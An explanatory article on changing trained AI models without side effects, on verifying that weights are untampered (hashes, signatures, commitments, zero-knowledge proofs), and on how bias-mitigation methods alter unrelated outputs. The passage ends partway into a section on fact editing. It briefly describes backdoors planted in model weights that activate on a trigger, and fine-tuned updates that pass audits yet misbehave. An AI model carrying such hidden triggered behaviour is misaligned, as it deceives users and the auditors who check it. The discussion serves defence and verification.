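# Changing a trained AI model without altering its other behaviour, and verifying that its weights have not been tampered with

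## What does it mean to change a trained model, and to check that it is unchanged?

A trained AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which together with a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions determine what the model computes from any input. Anyone who holds the weights can alter them, whether to correct a false fact, reduce a bias or plant something harmful. Engineers who alter a model want to change one behaviour and leave the others as they were, a machine learning problem known by names such as model editing and repair. People who rely on a model want assurance that its weights are the ones its developer produced, a problem that belongs largely to cryptography and computer security. The two problems are hard to separate because people who check a model usually care about its behaviour, but the most dependable checks apply to its weights.

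### Weights and training

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. In the usual design, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights are set during training by an algorithm, not by a programmer. The algorithm compares the model's output on an example with the desired output, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers of general-purpose models do this with billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The trained model before a given change is called the base model.

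In the simplest networks, training adds to each weight the product of three numbers: the error, the input that the weight multiplied, and a constant called the learning rate. An error on one example therefore changes every weight that had a non-zero input. Because many inputs use the same weights, the change also affects how the network responds to later inputs.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, with weights (2, 3). On the input (1, 0) it gives 2, and an engineer wants it to give 1. Setting w1 to 1 achieves this and leaves the output on (0, 1) at 3, but the output on (1, 1) falls from 5 to 4. This is a side effect, a change in behaviour outside the target of the edit. The engineer can restore the 5 by raising w2 to 4, but that changes the output on (0, 1) from 3 to 4.

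| Weights | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), base model | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

No choice of weights can produce the outputs 1, 3 and 5 together. The input (1, 1) is the sum of the other two inputs, so in this model its output is always the sum of their outputs, and 1 + 3 is not 5. An engineer can choose two weights to meet two independent requirements, but those requirements then fix both weights.

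Fine-tuning has the same problem, but it appears more gradually. One training step on (1, 0), with desired output 1 and a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from (2, 3) to (1, 3). A step on (1, 1), with desired output 5 and a learning rate of one half, then changes them to (1.5, 3.5), which corrects the second output but undoes half of the edit. If the engineer keeps alternating between the two examples, the weights settle towards (1, 4). The output on (0, 1) therefore rises from 3 towards 4, although that input is not in the training examples.

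Large models have billions of weights, so they can meet many requirements at once, but they must also handle vastly more possible inputs. They also represent features (properties of the input such as "is written in French") in overlapping ways, which makes it harder to change one without affecting others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence that networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions. In the standard account, a layer's internal state is a sum of directions, one for each feature, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A layer can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features overlap. Suppose one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). If an engineer deletes everything along the first direction, the second feature is reduced to (0, 0.8),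 and measuring it along its original direction gives 0.64 instead of 1.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) concludes that modifying one feature inevitably perturbs others whose directions overlap with it. This follows from simple geometry, but it is too strong as a claim about behaviour, because a later non-linear step can suppress small interference when few features are active at once, as Shi and colleagues explain. The clearest evidence also comes from toy models with known features, whereas in a trained network researchers have to estimate the features first. Overlap is still a good reason to expect side effects where nobody would think to look.

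### Target behaviour and preserved behaviour

An edit is a deliberate change to a trained model meant to alter one specified behaviour, the target behaviour. The behaviour it should leave unchanged is the preserved behaviour. *When control meets large language models* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which a change to the weights must make the model return a chosen answer y on a chosen input x, extend that change to closely related inputs, and keep the old outputs on unrelated ones. Researchers call these three requirements reliability, generalisation and locality.

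The third count is the difficult one, because "everything else stays the same" has no definite meaning until someone lists the inputs that make up "everything else" and states how much the outputs on them may change. In the two-weight model, even with the base model fixed and the target fixed at an output of 1 on (1, 0), which edits succeed depends on that list and tolerance. If the list contains only (0, 1), the weights (1, 3) are a perfect edit. If it contains only (1, 1), those weights fail and (1, 4) is perfect. If it contains both inputs and their outputs must stay exactly the same, no edit succeeds, but (1, 3.5) passes if each output may change by up to one half.

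*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs for a factual edit into two groups, those whose answers should change and those whose answers should not. When an editor changes the team a sportsman plays for, facts that depend on the team should change too, but the player's nationality should stay the same. Huang and colleagues score an editing method on the share of dependent facts that take their new values, and on the share of preserved facts that were right before the edit and wrong after it. An edit that changed one sentence and nothing else would do badly on the first score.

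Sometimes nobody knows whether an edit should change a fact or preserve it. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask what a model should believe after an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. The prime minister must live somewhere, but the edit gives no reason to prefer one address over another. Similarly, a model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots might conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from some third country, and the right probabilities depend on its other beliefs. These are old philosophical puzzles about belief revision, and they make the choice of which facts to preserve partly a matter of judgement. The lists of facts used in practice are also short. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which introduced a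 widely used benchmark for such edits, acknowledges that the benchmark covers a small fraction of the possible consequences and does not verify that distantly related facts survived.

The tolerance needs as much care as the list, because an average can hide changes. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and an altered copy gets five of those wrong but five others right. Accuracy is still 90 per cent, yet ten answers have changed. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in models that engineers had compressed to save memory, by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them. They called the changed answers flips.

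*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) counts flips more finely. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the flip rate is the share of positions at which its most probable next token changes. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals. The flip rate stayed close to the average total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. For example, if one model gives two candidate tokens 60 and 40 per cent and the other gives them 55 and 45, the total variation at that position is 0.05. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.05 over a long text corresponds to roughly one changed choice in twenty. A non-specialist can understand a tolerance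 stated this way, but it does not measure how far whole answers diverge, because Felicio gave both models the same preceding text at every position. In ordinary use, a changed token becomes part of the input for the next one.

### Integrity, provenance and behaviour

People who ask whether a model is "unchanged" may be asking about integrity, which means whether its weights are identical to a stated reference copy. They may instead be asking about provenance, the record of who produced the weights, from what data and by what process. Or they may want to know whether the model still behaves as it did.

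Integrity is the easiest to check, given access to the file. Felicio loaded one of the 19 models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from an unofficial public mirror and confirmed that its weight files had the same fingerprints as the official release, which rules out tampering by the mirror's operator. The match gives no information about the data behind the official release, and an exact copy of a sabotaged model would also pass this check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit outsourced fine-tuning, makes a related distinction. Matching fingerprints show that the stored records of a training run are intact, but only repeating some of the computation shows that the outside company performed it honestly.

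Neither unchanged weights nor unchanged behaviour guarantees the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the many ways to rewrite a network's weights without altering the function they compute. An integrity check rejects all of these changes, even though they are harmless. The simplest is to reorder the neurons in a layer, moving each neuron's weights with it. The network adds the neurons' contributions together, so their order doesn't affect the sum, and a layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. Another is rescaling, for which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the formula. Many networks use a neuron that outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing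 weights by the same number leaves the result unchanged. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turn an input of 1 into 6, as do weights of 4 and 1.5.

Identical weights guarantee identical behaviour only if the computer runs them in the same way. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case: a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions, so a customer's answer may depend on how busy the server was. In the tests reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), adding other requests to the batch generally changed the outputs. Separate cards of the same chip model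 gave identical outputs, so manufacturing differences between chips seem not to matter.

Differences that start in the last decimal places can grow large enough to change a model's answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports earlier measurements in which researchers varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 set-ups, even though the model always chose its most probable token. A checker who can fix the hardware and software, and who uses routines whose results do not depend on the batch, can rerun the model and demand an exact match. Customers comparing several providers can rarely do this, and *DiFR* (2025) argues that they will need statistical tests that tolerate harmless numerical variation. Such tests again require someone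 to choose how much variation to allow.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A fixed public procedure turns a file of any size into a string of set length (64 characters for SHA-256, the method behind Felicio's check), and in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. Two people with copies of a long contract could check that they match by reading the hashes to each other over the telephone. The hashes don't show how much two files differ, so changing the last digit of one weight produces the same kind of mismatch as substituting another model.

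A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data. It works like a sealed bid, which the bidder cannot change after submitting it and rivals cannot read. Cryptographers call these two properties binding and hiding. A developer can commit to secret weights in the same way and later answer questions about them without being able to substitute different ones.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key endorsed a particular file. Its value depends on the entire file, so a forger cannot reuse it on a different one. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but a valid signature may still come from a stolen key or from a holder who endorsed a bad file.

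A prover makes a claim about a model, and a verifier checks it without assuming that the prover is honest. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier becomes convinced that a statement about hidden data is true but learns nothing else about the data. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, keeps it face down and claims that it is red. They can prove this by laying out all 26 black cards from the rest of the pack, which gives no hint about which red card they drew. Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs usually leave some chance that a false claim will pass, but their designers make that chance negligibly small.

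### Who needs to check

Developers need these checks because models pass between teams. Google, introducing software for signing models, describes a typical application as the work of three teams, often at different companies. One trains a large model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into a product. Between stages, the weights are often stored in an online repository called a model hub. At each handover, an intruder could alter the weights slightly or insert a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. A company that downloads the model can compute a hash of the file, verify a signature and run any tests it likes, but it normally has to take the developer's word for how the model was trained.

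The customer of a remote service sees only the answers, and so has much less evidence of whether the model has changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may silently put a new or fine-tuned version behind an unchanged model name. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help customers notice such changes, but OpenAI itself issues the fingerprint. Answers can also change while every weight stays the same, because the service includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with content processing and web access.

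An auditor or regulator may have the authority to ask questions but no right to see the weights, which are often a company's most valuable secret. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, design proofs for this situation. A trusted provider commits to a base model, an untrusted fine-tuner commits to the altered one, and the verifier checks that the difference between the two obeys a stated rule, for example that only a limited number of weights changed. Shang and colleagues state that an update can obey such a rule and still make the model behave badly, so the auditor must also test behaviour.

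## What does bias-mitigation research leave unmeasured?

Bias mitigation means changing a model, its training data or its outputs so that its results depend less on characteristics such as sex, race or religion. Researchers have many ways to measure whether the target behaviour changed, but they have paid much less attention to whether other behaviour stayed the same. The problem is easiest to see in classifiers, which sort each case into one of a few categories, because anyone with the original and modified versions can count the cases whose category changed.

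### Fairness measures for classifiers

Suppose a bank uses a model to accept or refuse loan applicants. A group fairness measure compares the model's decisions for two groups, such as men and women. Demographic parity requires the model to accept the same proportion of each group, or P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1), where Ŷ = 1 means that the model accepts the applicant and S is the applicant's group. Models rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers often report the p%-rule, which is the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher. If a model accepts 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, its p%-rule is 50 per cent, whereas parity would give 100 per cent.

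Demographic parity does not depend on whether applicants would repay. Equalized odds requires the model to accept the same proportion of men and women among those who would repay, and the same proportion among those who would default. A common score adds the gaps between men's and women's acceptance rates in these two groups, so 0 is perfect. The two standards can conflict. If 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women would repay, a model that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds, but its p%-rule (the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's) would be only 67 per cent.

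Engineers can intervene to reduce bias at three stages. Pre-processing methods alter the training data. In-processing methods alter the training, for example by adding a penalty for unfairness. Post-processing methods leave the trained model as it is and adjust its decisions, for example by setting a different acceptance threshold for each group. Pre-processing and in-processing normally produce a new model, and nothing in their objectives keeps it close to the old one.

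### Equal scores, different people

The table shows a model's decisions on six loan applicants, three men and three women, together with two possible corrections.

| Applicant | Would repay? | Base model | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| Ben | no | accept | **refuse** | accept |
| Carl | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Dora | yes | accept | accept | accept |
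| Eve | yes | refuse | refuse | **accept** |
| Fay | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The base model accepts two of the three men and one of the three women, so its p%-rule is 50 per cent, and it classifies four of the six applicants correctly. Both corrections raise the p%-rule to 100 per cent, classify five applicants correctly and reduce the sum of the two equalized-odds gaps from 1 to 0.5. But correction A takes a loan away from Ben, so the bank accepts a third of applicants, while correction B gives one to Eve, so it accepts two-thirds.

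Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *When mitigating bias is unfair* to introduce FRAME, a set of tests that measure how many people a correction affects, who they are and whether they gain or lose. They applied FRAME to five datasets standard in fairness research. For each dataset, they trained a neural network for accuracy alone, then applied five mitigation methods for demographic parity, covering all three stages, and three for equalized odds. Where possible, they tuned the methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness. They then listed the people whose predictions each method changed.

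The lists had little in common. Krco and colleagues divided the number of people whose outcomes every method changed by the number whose outcomes at least one method changed. The result was below 9 per cent on every dataset, and below 2 per cent for demographic parity on a dataset of credit card customers. This is a strict measure, because a single method that affects different people from the others can bring the figure close to zero.

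Krco and colleagues trained each of five methods ten times on Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An in-processing method called exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.89 per cent of predictions in an average run, but only 0.06 per cent of predictions changed in every one of the ten runs. Whether it affected a particular person was therefore largely a matter of chance. The method was also less accurate on Adult than the other methods, at 77 per cent against 82 to 83 per cent for three of them, so it was not an equivalent alternative. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, it changed 31.12 per cent of predictions in an average run and 29.70 per cent in every run, so it affected mostly the same people each time. The instability depends on the method and the data, and some methods avoid it. Reject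 option classification, for example, is a post-processing method that uses a fixed rule to flip predictions the base model is unsure about, and it changed the predictions for the same people every time.

Stable methods can still differ greatly in whom they help. The next table gives results for Adult from Krco and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Accuracy | Men predicted to have a high income | Women predicted to have a high income |
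|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.45% | 27.89% | 8.77% |
| Learning fair representations (pre-processing) | 81.66% | 17.43% | 17.87% |
| Adversarial debiasing (in-processing) | 83.15% | 14.48% | 14.12% |
| Reject option classification (post-processing) | 82.25% | 9.32% | 8.77% |

All three methods nearly equalised the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. Learning fair representations doubled the women's rate and lowered the men's. Reject option classification cut the men's rate by two-thirds and left the women's unchanged, which critics call levelling down. If a favourable prediction meant a loan, reject option classification would leave no woman better off. Yet the two methods have similar accuracy and p%-rule scores.

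A good overall score can also hide groups that the correction missed. The methods tested on the Adult dataset reached a p%-rule of at least 90 per cent overall, but among people under 26 it stayed below 50 per cent for every method except reject option classification, which did slightly better. Some changes worked against parity by taking a favourable prediction from a woman or giving one to a man. These made up more than 37 per cent of the changes from exponentiated gradient reduction and 15 per cent of those from learning fair representations. Krco and colleagues suggest these changes may be by-products of larger adjustments that keep the model accurate.

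Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, compared how people were ranked within each group before and after bias mitigation. A classifier usually gives each person a score and accepts those above a threshold, so it also ranks people. They measured the change in ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap. A tau of 1 means an identical ranking, and 0 means that half of all pairs have swapped. On the Adult dataset, a method called learning fair representations gave a tau of 0.002 among women and 0.034 among men, so a person's new position had almost nothing to do with the old one. On a dataset of law students, an in-processing method gave a tau of −0.758, close to a complete reversal. They used each method's default settings, and careful tuning might have given better results.

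Goethals and colleagues prove that whether reordering people within a group is justified depends on where the bias lies. Suppose the base model ranks women correctly among themselves and men correctly among themselves, but gives each woman 90 per cent of the score that an equally qualified man would get. Accepting men above 0.5 and women above 0.45 corrects this completely without changing anyone's rank within their group. Changing the ranks makes sense only if the base model also treats some women unfairly compared with other women, or some men compared with other men. Many of the mitigation methods they tested reorder people with no stated assumption that such unfairness exists.

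They also found that mitigation can greatly change how many people a model selects. In the Adult dataset, where 23.9 per cent of people have a high income, one corrected model predicted a high income for 0.5 per cent and another for 39.3 per cent. This matters when only a limited number of people can be selected. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates fairness corrections for systems that warn universities about students who may need help. Advisers can contact only a limited share of students, so a correction that works by flagging many more is of little practical use.

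Some effects do not show up in a model's decisions. One is the effect on recourse, which is how much a refused applicant would have to change, for instance by paying off debt, to be accepted next time. Recourse can be harder for one group than for another. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) reports tests on credit datasets in which pre-processing methods changed the usual fairness scores, but gains on those scores did not reliably make recourse more equal. A method that gave more weight to disadvantaged people near the boundary between acceptance and refusal did better on both fairness scores and equality of recourse.

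### Limiting the number of changed decisions

If an organisation cares how many decisions change, it can include this in the objective. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, give a practical reason for doing so. Companies often pay experts to validate a model before they use it, and a heavily altered model may need validating again. The authors state the problem as follows:

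- maximise the accuracy of the new decisions Ŷ
- subject to fairness(Ŷ) ≥ τ
- and P(Ŷ ≠ Ŷ_f) ≤ p

Here Ŷ_f is the base model's decisions, τ is the minimum acceptable fairness and p is the largest share of decisions that may change. (The published formula has "min" in front of the accuracy, evidently by mistake.) Setting p to 0 forbids any change, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary mitigation problem. The list of behaviour to preserve covers every case the model will decide, and the tolerance is p.

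The fairness floor and the cap on changed decisions may be incompatible. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, which gives a p%-rule of 50 per cent, and an engineer may change ten decisions. Accepting ten more women gives 40/60, or 67 per cent. Refusing ten of the men gives 30/50, or 60 per cent, and five changes of each kind give 35/55, or 64 per cent. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, until the groups reach parity, the best result always comes from using only one kind of change, so no choice of ten decisions can reach a floor of 80 per cent here. The theorem does not account for accuracy, so a mixture may be reasonable in a real method.

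The COMMOD algorithm leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a small correction network after it. The base model gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and accepts those above 0.5. COMMOD first converts the score s to a logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which is positive for scores above 0.5 and negative for those below. It then multiplies the logit by a number r(x), which the correction network computes from the person's details x, and converts the result back to a score. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged. If someone has a score of 0.6, a factor of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.55 and they are still accepted, while a factor of −1 lowers it to 0.4 and they are refused. A decision flips only when r(x) is negative, so checking the sign of r(x) shows whose outcome has changed.

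COMMOD trains r(x) with three objectives. The corrected scores must predict the true outcomes well. They must also prevent a second network, called an adversary, from accurately predicting each person's group from the corrected score. Finally, a penalty equal to the squared distance between r(x) and 1 discourages unnecessary corrections. This penalty only approximates the cap in the formal problem. A factor of 3 flips no decisions but incurs a penalty of 4, whereas a factor of −0.1 flips a decision and incurs a penalty of 1.21. COMMOD therefore encourages a small number of changes but doesn't guarantee that the number will stay below p.

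The correction network is kept simple so that people can understand it. It combines the input features into a few weighted sums, called concepts, and adds these together to get r(x). In an example on COMPAS with two concepts, one responded mainly to older defendants and made a changed decision more likely, while the other responded to a particular category of crime and made a change less likely. The correction changed 8 per cent of predictions, raising the p%-rule from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowering accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62.

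Across a range of settings, COMMOD changed fewer predictions than competing methods with similar accuracy and fairness, although the difference was small where the fairness requirement was weak. The evidence is narrow because Di Gennaro and colleagues used only COMPAS and a dataset of law students, and their base model was logistic regression, a simple method that has one weight for each input feature. Few other researchers have tried to minimise changes to predictions. An earlier version of the work, *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2024), compares 12 post-processing methods and marks only three as doing so explicitly. One was their own, and the other two came from a single paper.

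### Measuring bias in language models

A language model can produce any text, so there is no short list of decisions to compare. Researchers often use StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a model three ways to complete a text. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotypical completion is "soft", the anti-stereotypical one is "determined", and the meaningless one is "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version than to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score, which measures coherence, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful completion than to the meaningless one.

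A third score, ICAT, combines the two by multiplying the coherence score by min(SS, 100 − SS)/50, where SS is the stereotype score. A model with coherence 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72, while one with coherence 70 and a perfect stereotype score of 50 gets 70. Removing all measured bias can therefore lower ICAT if coherence falls enough, so a drop in ICAT does not necessarily mean that a model has become more biased. Results for a method called BiasEdit show that a rise can also be misleading.

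*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu et al., 2025) adapts techniques for rewriting single facts in a language model. It trains small auxiliary networks to calculate changes to the weights in a few chosen layers. A debiasing loss pushes the model to give the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences the same probability. A retention loss penalises any change that editing makes to the probability of the meaningless sentence. Training minimises the sum of the debiasing loss and the retention loss, with the retention loss multiplied by a coefficient λ.

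The retention loss reduced the drop in coherence of GPT2-medium, a small older model, from 52–62 points to 2–9 points. But it explicitly protects only the probability the model gives to sentences such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". It places no direct constraint on factual answers, translations or other kinds of bias.

Even coherence was only partly protected. In Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, BiasEdit moved the stereotype score for gender from 72.25 to 49.18, close to the ideal of 50, but lowered coherence by 13.42 points. Under the ICAT formula, the model's score still rises from about 53 to 81, so the gain in fairness conceals the loss of coherence. Llama3's accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 70.00 to 65.18 per cent, while other tests of general ability showed smaller drops. Xu and colleagues describe these effects as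 slight. The net fall on BoolQ means that at least 4.8 per cent of answers changed, but the total could be much higher because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

The measured effect of an edit can also depend on the benchmark's exact wording. Xu and colleagues replaced the key words in the test sentences with synonyms, and in most cases the edited models were still close to unbiased. For gender in Mistral-7B, however, the edit introduced a bias on the reworded sentences. It raised the stereotype score from 48.20, close to the unbiased score of 50, to 58.17.

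Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, report better preservation with a method called BiasUnlearn. It trains the model to make stereotypical sentences less probable and anti-stereotypical ones more probable, while a penalty keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the base model's. If the stereotype score for a category falls below 50, the two sets swap roles to stop the training from creating the opposite bias. The weight updates are low-rank, meaning that a few pairs of vectors can describe the change to a weight matrix.

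On four models, BiasUnlearn brought the overall stereotype scores to between 49.9 and 51.7 and lowered coherence by only 0.2 to 1.42 points. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also ran BiasEdit, which lowered Llama3-8B's coherence by 26 points. Versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B fine-tuned to follow instructions had nearly the same average scores before and after BiasUnlearn on tests that included sentiment analysis, grammar and conversation. Adding the weight changes computed for the original Llama3-8B to its instruction-following version also lowered that version's stereotype score from 66.04 to 50.75.

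The BiasUnlearn paper concludes that its method separates the weights responsible for bias from the rest. Its averages are good evidence that the method does little general damage, but they cannot establish such a clean separation. The paper acknowledges that biases such as those about race and religion may share features, and that correcting one also adjusts weights involved in the other.

### Spillover between biases

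Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested directly whether correcting one bias affects others. They applied four methods to each of ten models from seven families, targeting bias about gender, profession, race and religion in turn, which made 160 interventions. They measured the effect of each intervention on all four kinds of bias, giving 640 evaluations, 160 of the targeted bias and 480 of the other three.

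Two of the methods, logit steering and activation patching, change the model's internal state while it runs. To find a direction for gender, for example, the researchers feed the model contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", subtract the resulting internal states and find the main direction of the differences. They then remove everything along that direction, in one layer for logit steering and in the last five layers for activation patching. This also weakens any other features that overlap with that direction. A third method puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes in front of the text. The fourth, BiasEdit, is the only one that changes the model's weights.

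Chand and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in ICAT on the targeted bias in 20.6 per cent of the 160 interventions. On untargeted biases, ICAT became significantly worse in 31.5 per cent of the 480 evaluations. Interventions against racial bias lowered ICAT by an average of 1.70 points on race itself and 3.20 points on profession. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score on its target in 72.5 per cent of runs, compared with 35 per cent for logit steering, but its results varied the most of any method.

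These results make it hard to assume that correcting one bias will leave others unchanged. But more than two-thirds of the spillover evaluations found no significant harm, and some found benefits, so the results do not establish the paper's conclusion that every correction causes some harm. The three largest improvements in untargeted stereotype scores came from BiasEdit; coherence also rose in two of those cases but fell by more than 20 per cent in the third. Because the headline figures use ICAT, some of the harm in them may be lost coherence rather than increased stereotyping.

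After minor filtering, the StereoSet benchmark had 976 items about race but only 78 about religion, so a single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points and the race score by 0.1. Religion showed both the largest beneficial spillovers and the largest harmful ones. Either noisy measurement or real entanglement between biases could produce this pattern. Chand and colleagues also cite critics who found spelling and grammar errors in StereoSet and who doubt that all its stereotypes are harmful. Its examples reflect the attitudes of modern English-speaking societies.

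The study may also have tested BiasEdit unfairly. For consistency, Chand and colleagues applied it to the second-to-last layer of every model, but Xu and colleagues had found that the best layers to edit varied by model. Xu and colleagues edited the last three layers of Mistral-7B, for example, and the last two of Llama3-8B. Chand and colleagues also used StereoSet items in which the completion is a separate sentence, although the method was designed for single words within a sentence. An engineer who chose the layers carefully might see less spillover.

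Later studies have found spillover in both directions. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three large language models to reduce gender bias and then tested them on nine characteristics. Overall scores improved consistently, but fairness worsened on ambiguous questions, where the text does not give enough information to settle the answer. The decline was clearest for physical appearance, where it was highly significant in all three models, and also appeared for sexual orientation and disability. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark and had a similar format, so part of the effect may come from the models learning the format.

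*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in BERT, ALBERT and TinyBERT, all small models by current standards. Correcting only gender and racial bias also improved scores for socioeconomic status, nationality, religion and physical appearance. The overall stereotype score fell from 60.48 to 51.86 for BERT and from 58.16 to 46.22 for TinyBERT, which ended below the ideal of 50 but closer to it than before. The two studies disagree about physical appearance, but they used different models, methods and tests, so neither result disproves the other.

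Research on a different kind of bias suggests why correcting one bias can either help or harm another. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines misleading cues that sway a model's answers, such as a user's stated opinion. Removing the internal direction associated with one such bias always reduced that bias the most, but also reduced others to some extent. This would be expected if the biases' representations partly overlap. The effect of a correction on another bias would then depend on how the two overlap in a particular model.

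Most of the evidence about spillover comes from fairly small models. Those in Chand and colleagues' study have between 1 and 7 billion weights. The smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so larger models may tolerate corrections better, but this trend is a weak basis for predictions about commercial models, which can be far larger.

### Which other outputs changed

Researchers usually measure the bias they set out to reduce, then check that accuracy on some general test has not fallen much. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, Malik (2026) trained a program to adjust the last layer of a model that detects toxic comments, rewarding the program when the model became less biased and stayed accurate. In the better of two versions, accuracy on a test set designed to expose bias rose from 54.5 to 62.2 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 79.7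 to 74.9 per cent. These averages do not show which comments the model now classifies differently.

Broader evaluations often follow the same pattern. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) presents KnowBias, a method that strengthens neurons associated with recognising bias. The paper evaluates the method in three language models, using several bias benchmarks and three demographic characteristics, and checks general reasoning with elementary science questions. This is good evidence that the method reduces bias with little loss of average ability. A user who needs the model to summarise contracts as it did before would still have to test that separately.

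Most bias-mitigation studies measure the targeted bias and overall accuracy or coherence, and some measure other biases, but few report which individual outputs changed outside the target. These changes are not difficult to measure. FRAME requires only the predictions of the old and new classifiers on the same cases. For a language model, an engineer could give both versions a large set of unrelated prompts and count the answers that flip, as Dutta and colleagues and Felicio did for compressed models. Someone would still have to examine those answers, because a flip may correct a mistake or introduce one.

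A full record of changed decisions covers only the inputs tested. COMMOD's figure of 8 per cent, for instance, applies to the people in a held-out part of COMPAS, and the share could differ in a population with a different mix of ages or offences. An engineer needs a mathematical guarantee to be certain about inputs outside the test set, and researchers have so far obtained such guarantees mainly for restricted kinds of model and repair.

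## Can one fact be rewritten in a language model without damaging the rest?

Researchers who edit language models have mostly worked on single facts, because a fact is short and the model's answer is easy to check. An engineer might test a method by making a model say that Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris. The best-known methods use a formula to calculate the necessary change to one or a few weight matrices. A handful of such edits usually does little visible harm, but thousands have ruined many of the models tested. The newest methods allow more edits before this damage occurs, but no published method rules it out.

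### A layer as a store of facts

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The network multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to get a vector k, and multiplies k by a second matrix, W, to get the output v = Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a store of facts. The key k identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v carries what the model has learned about it.

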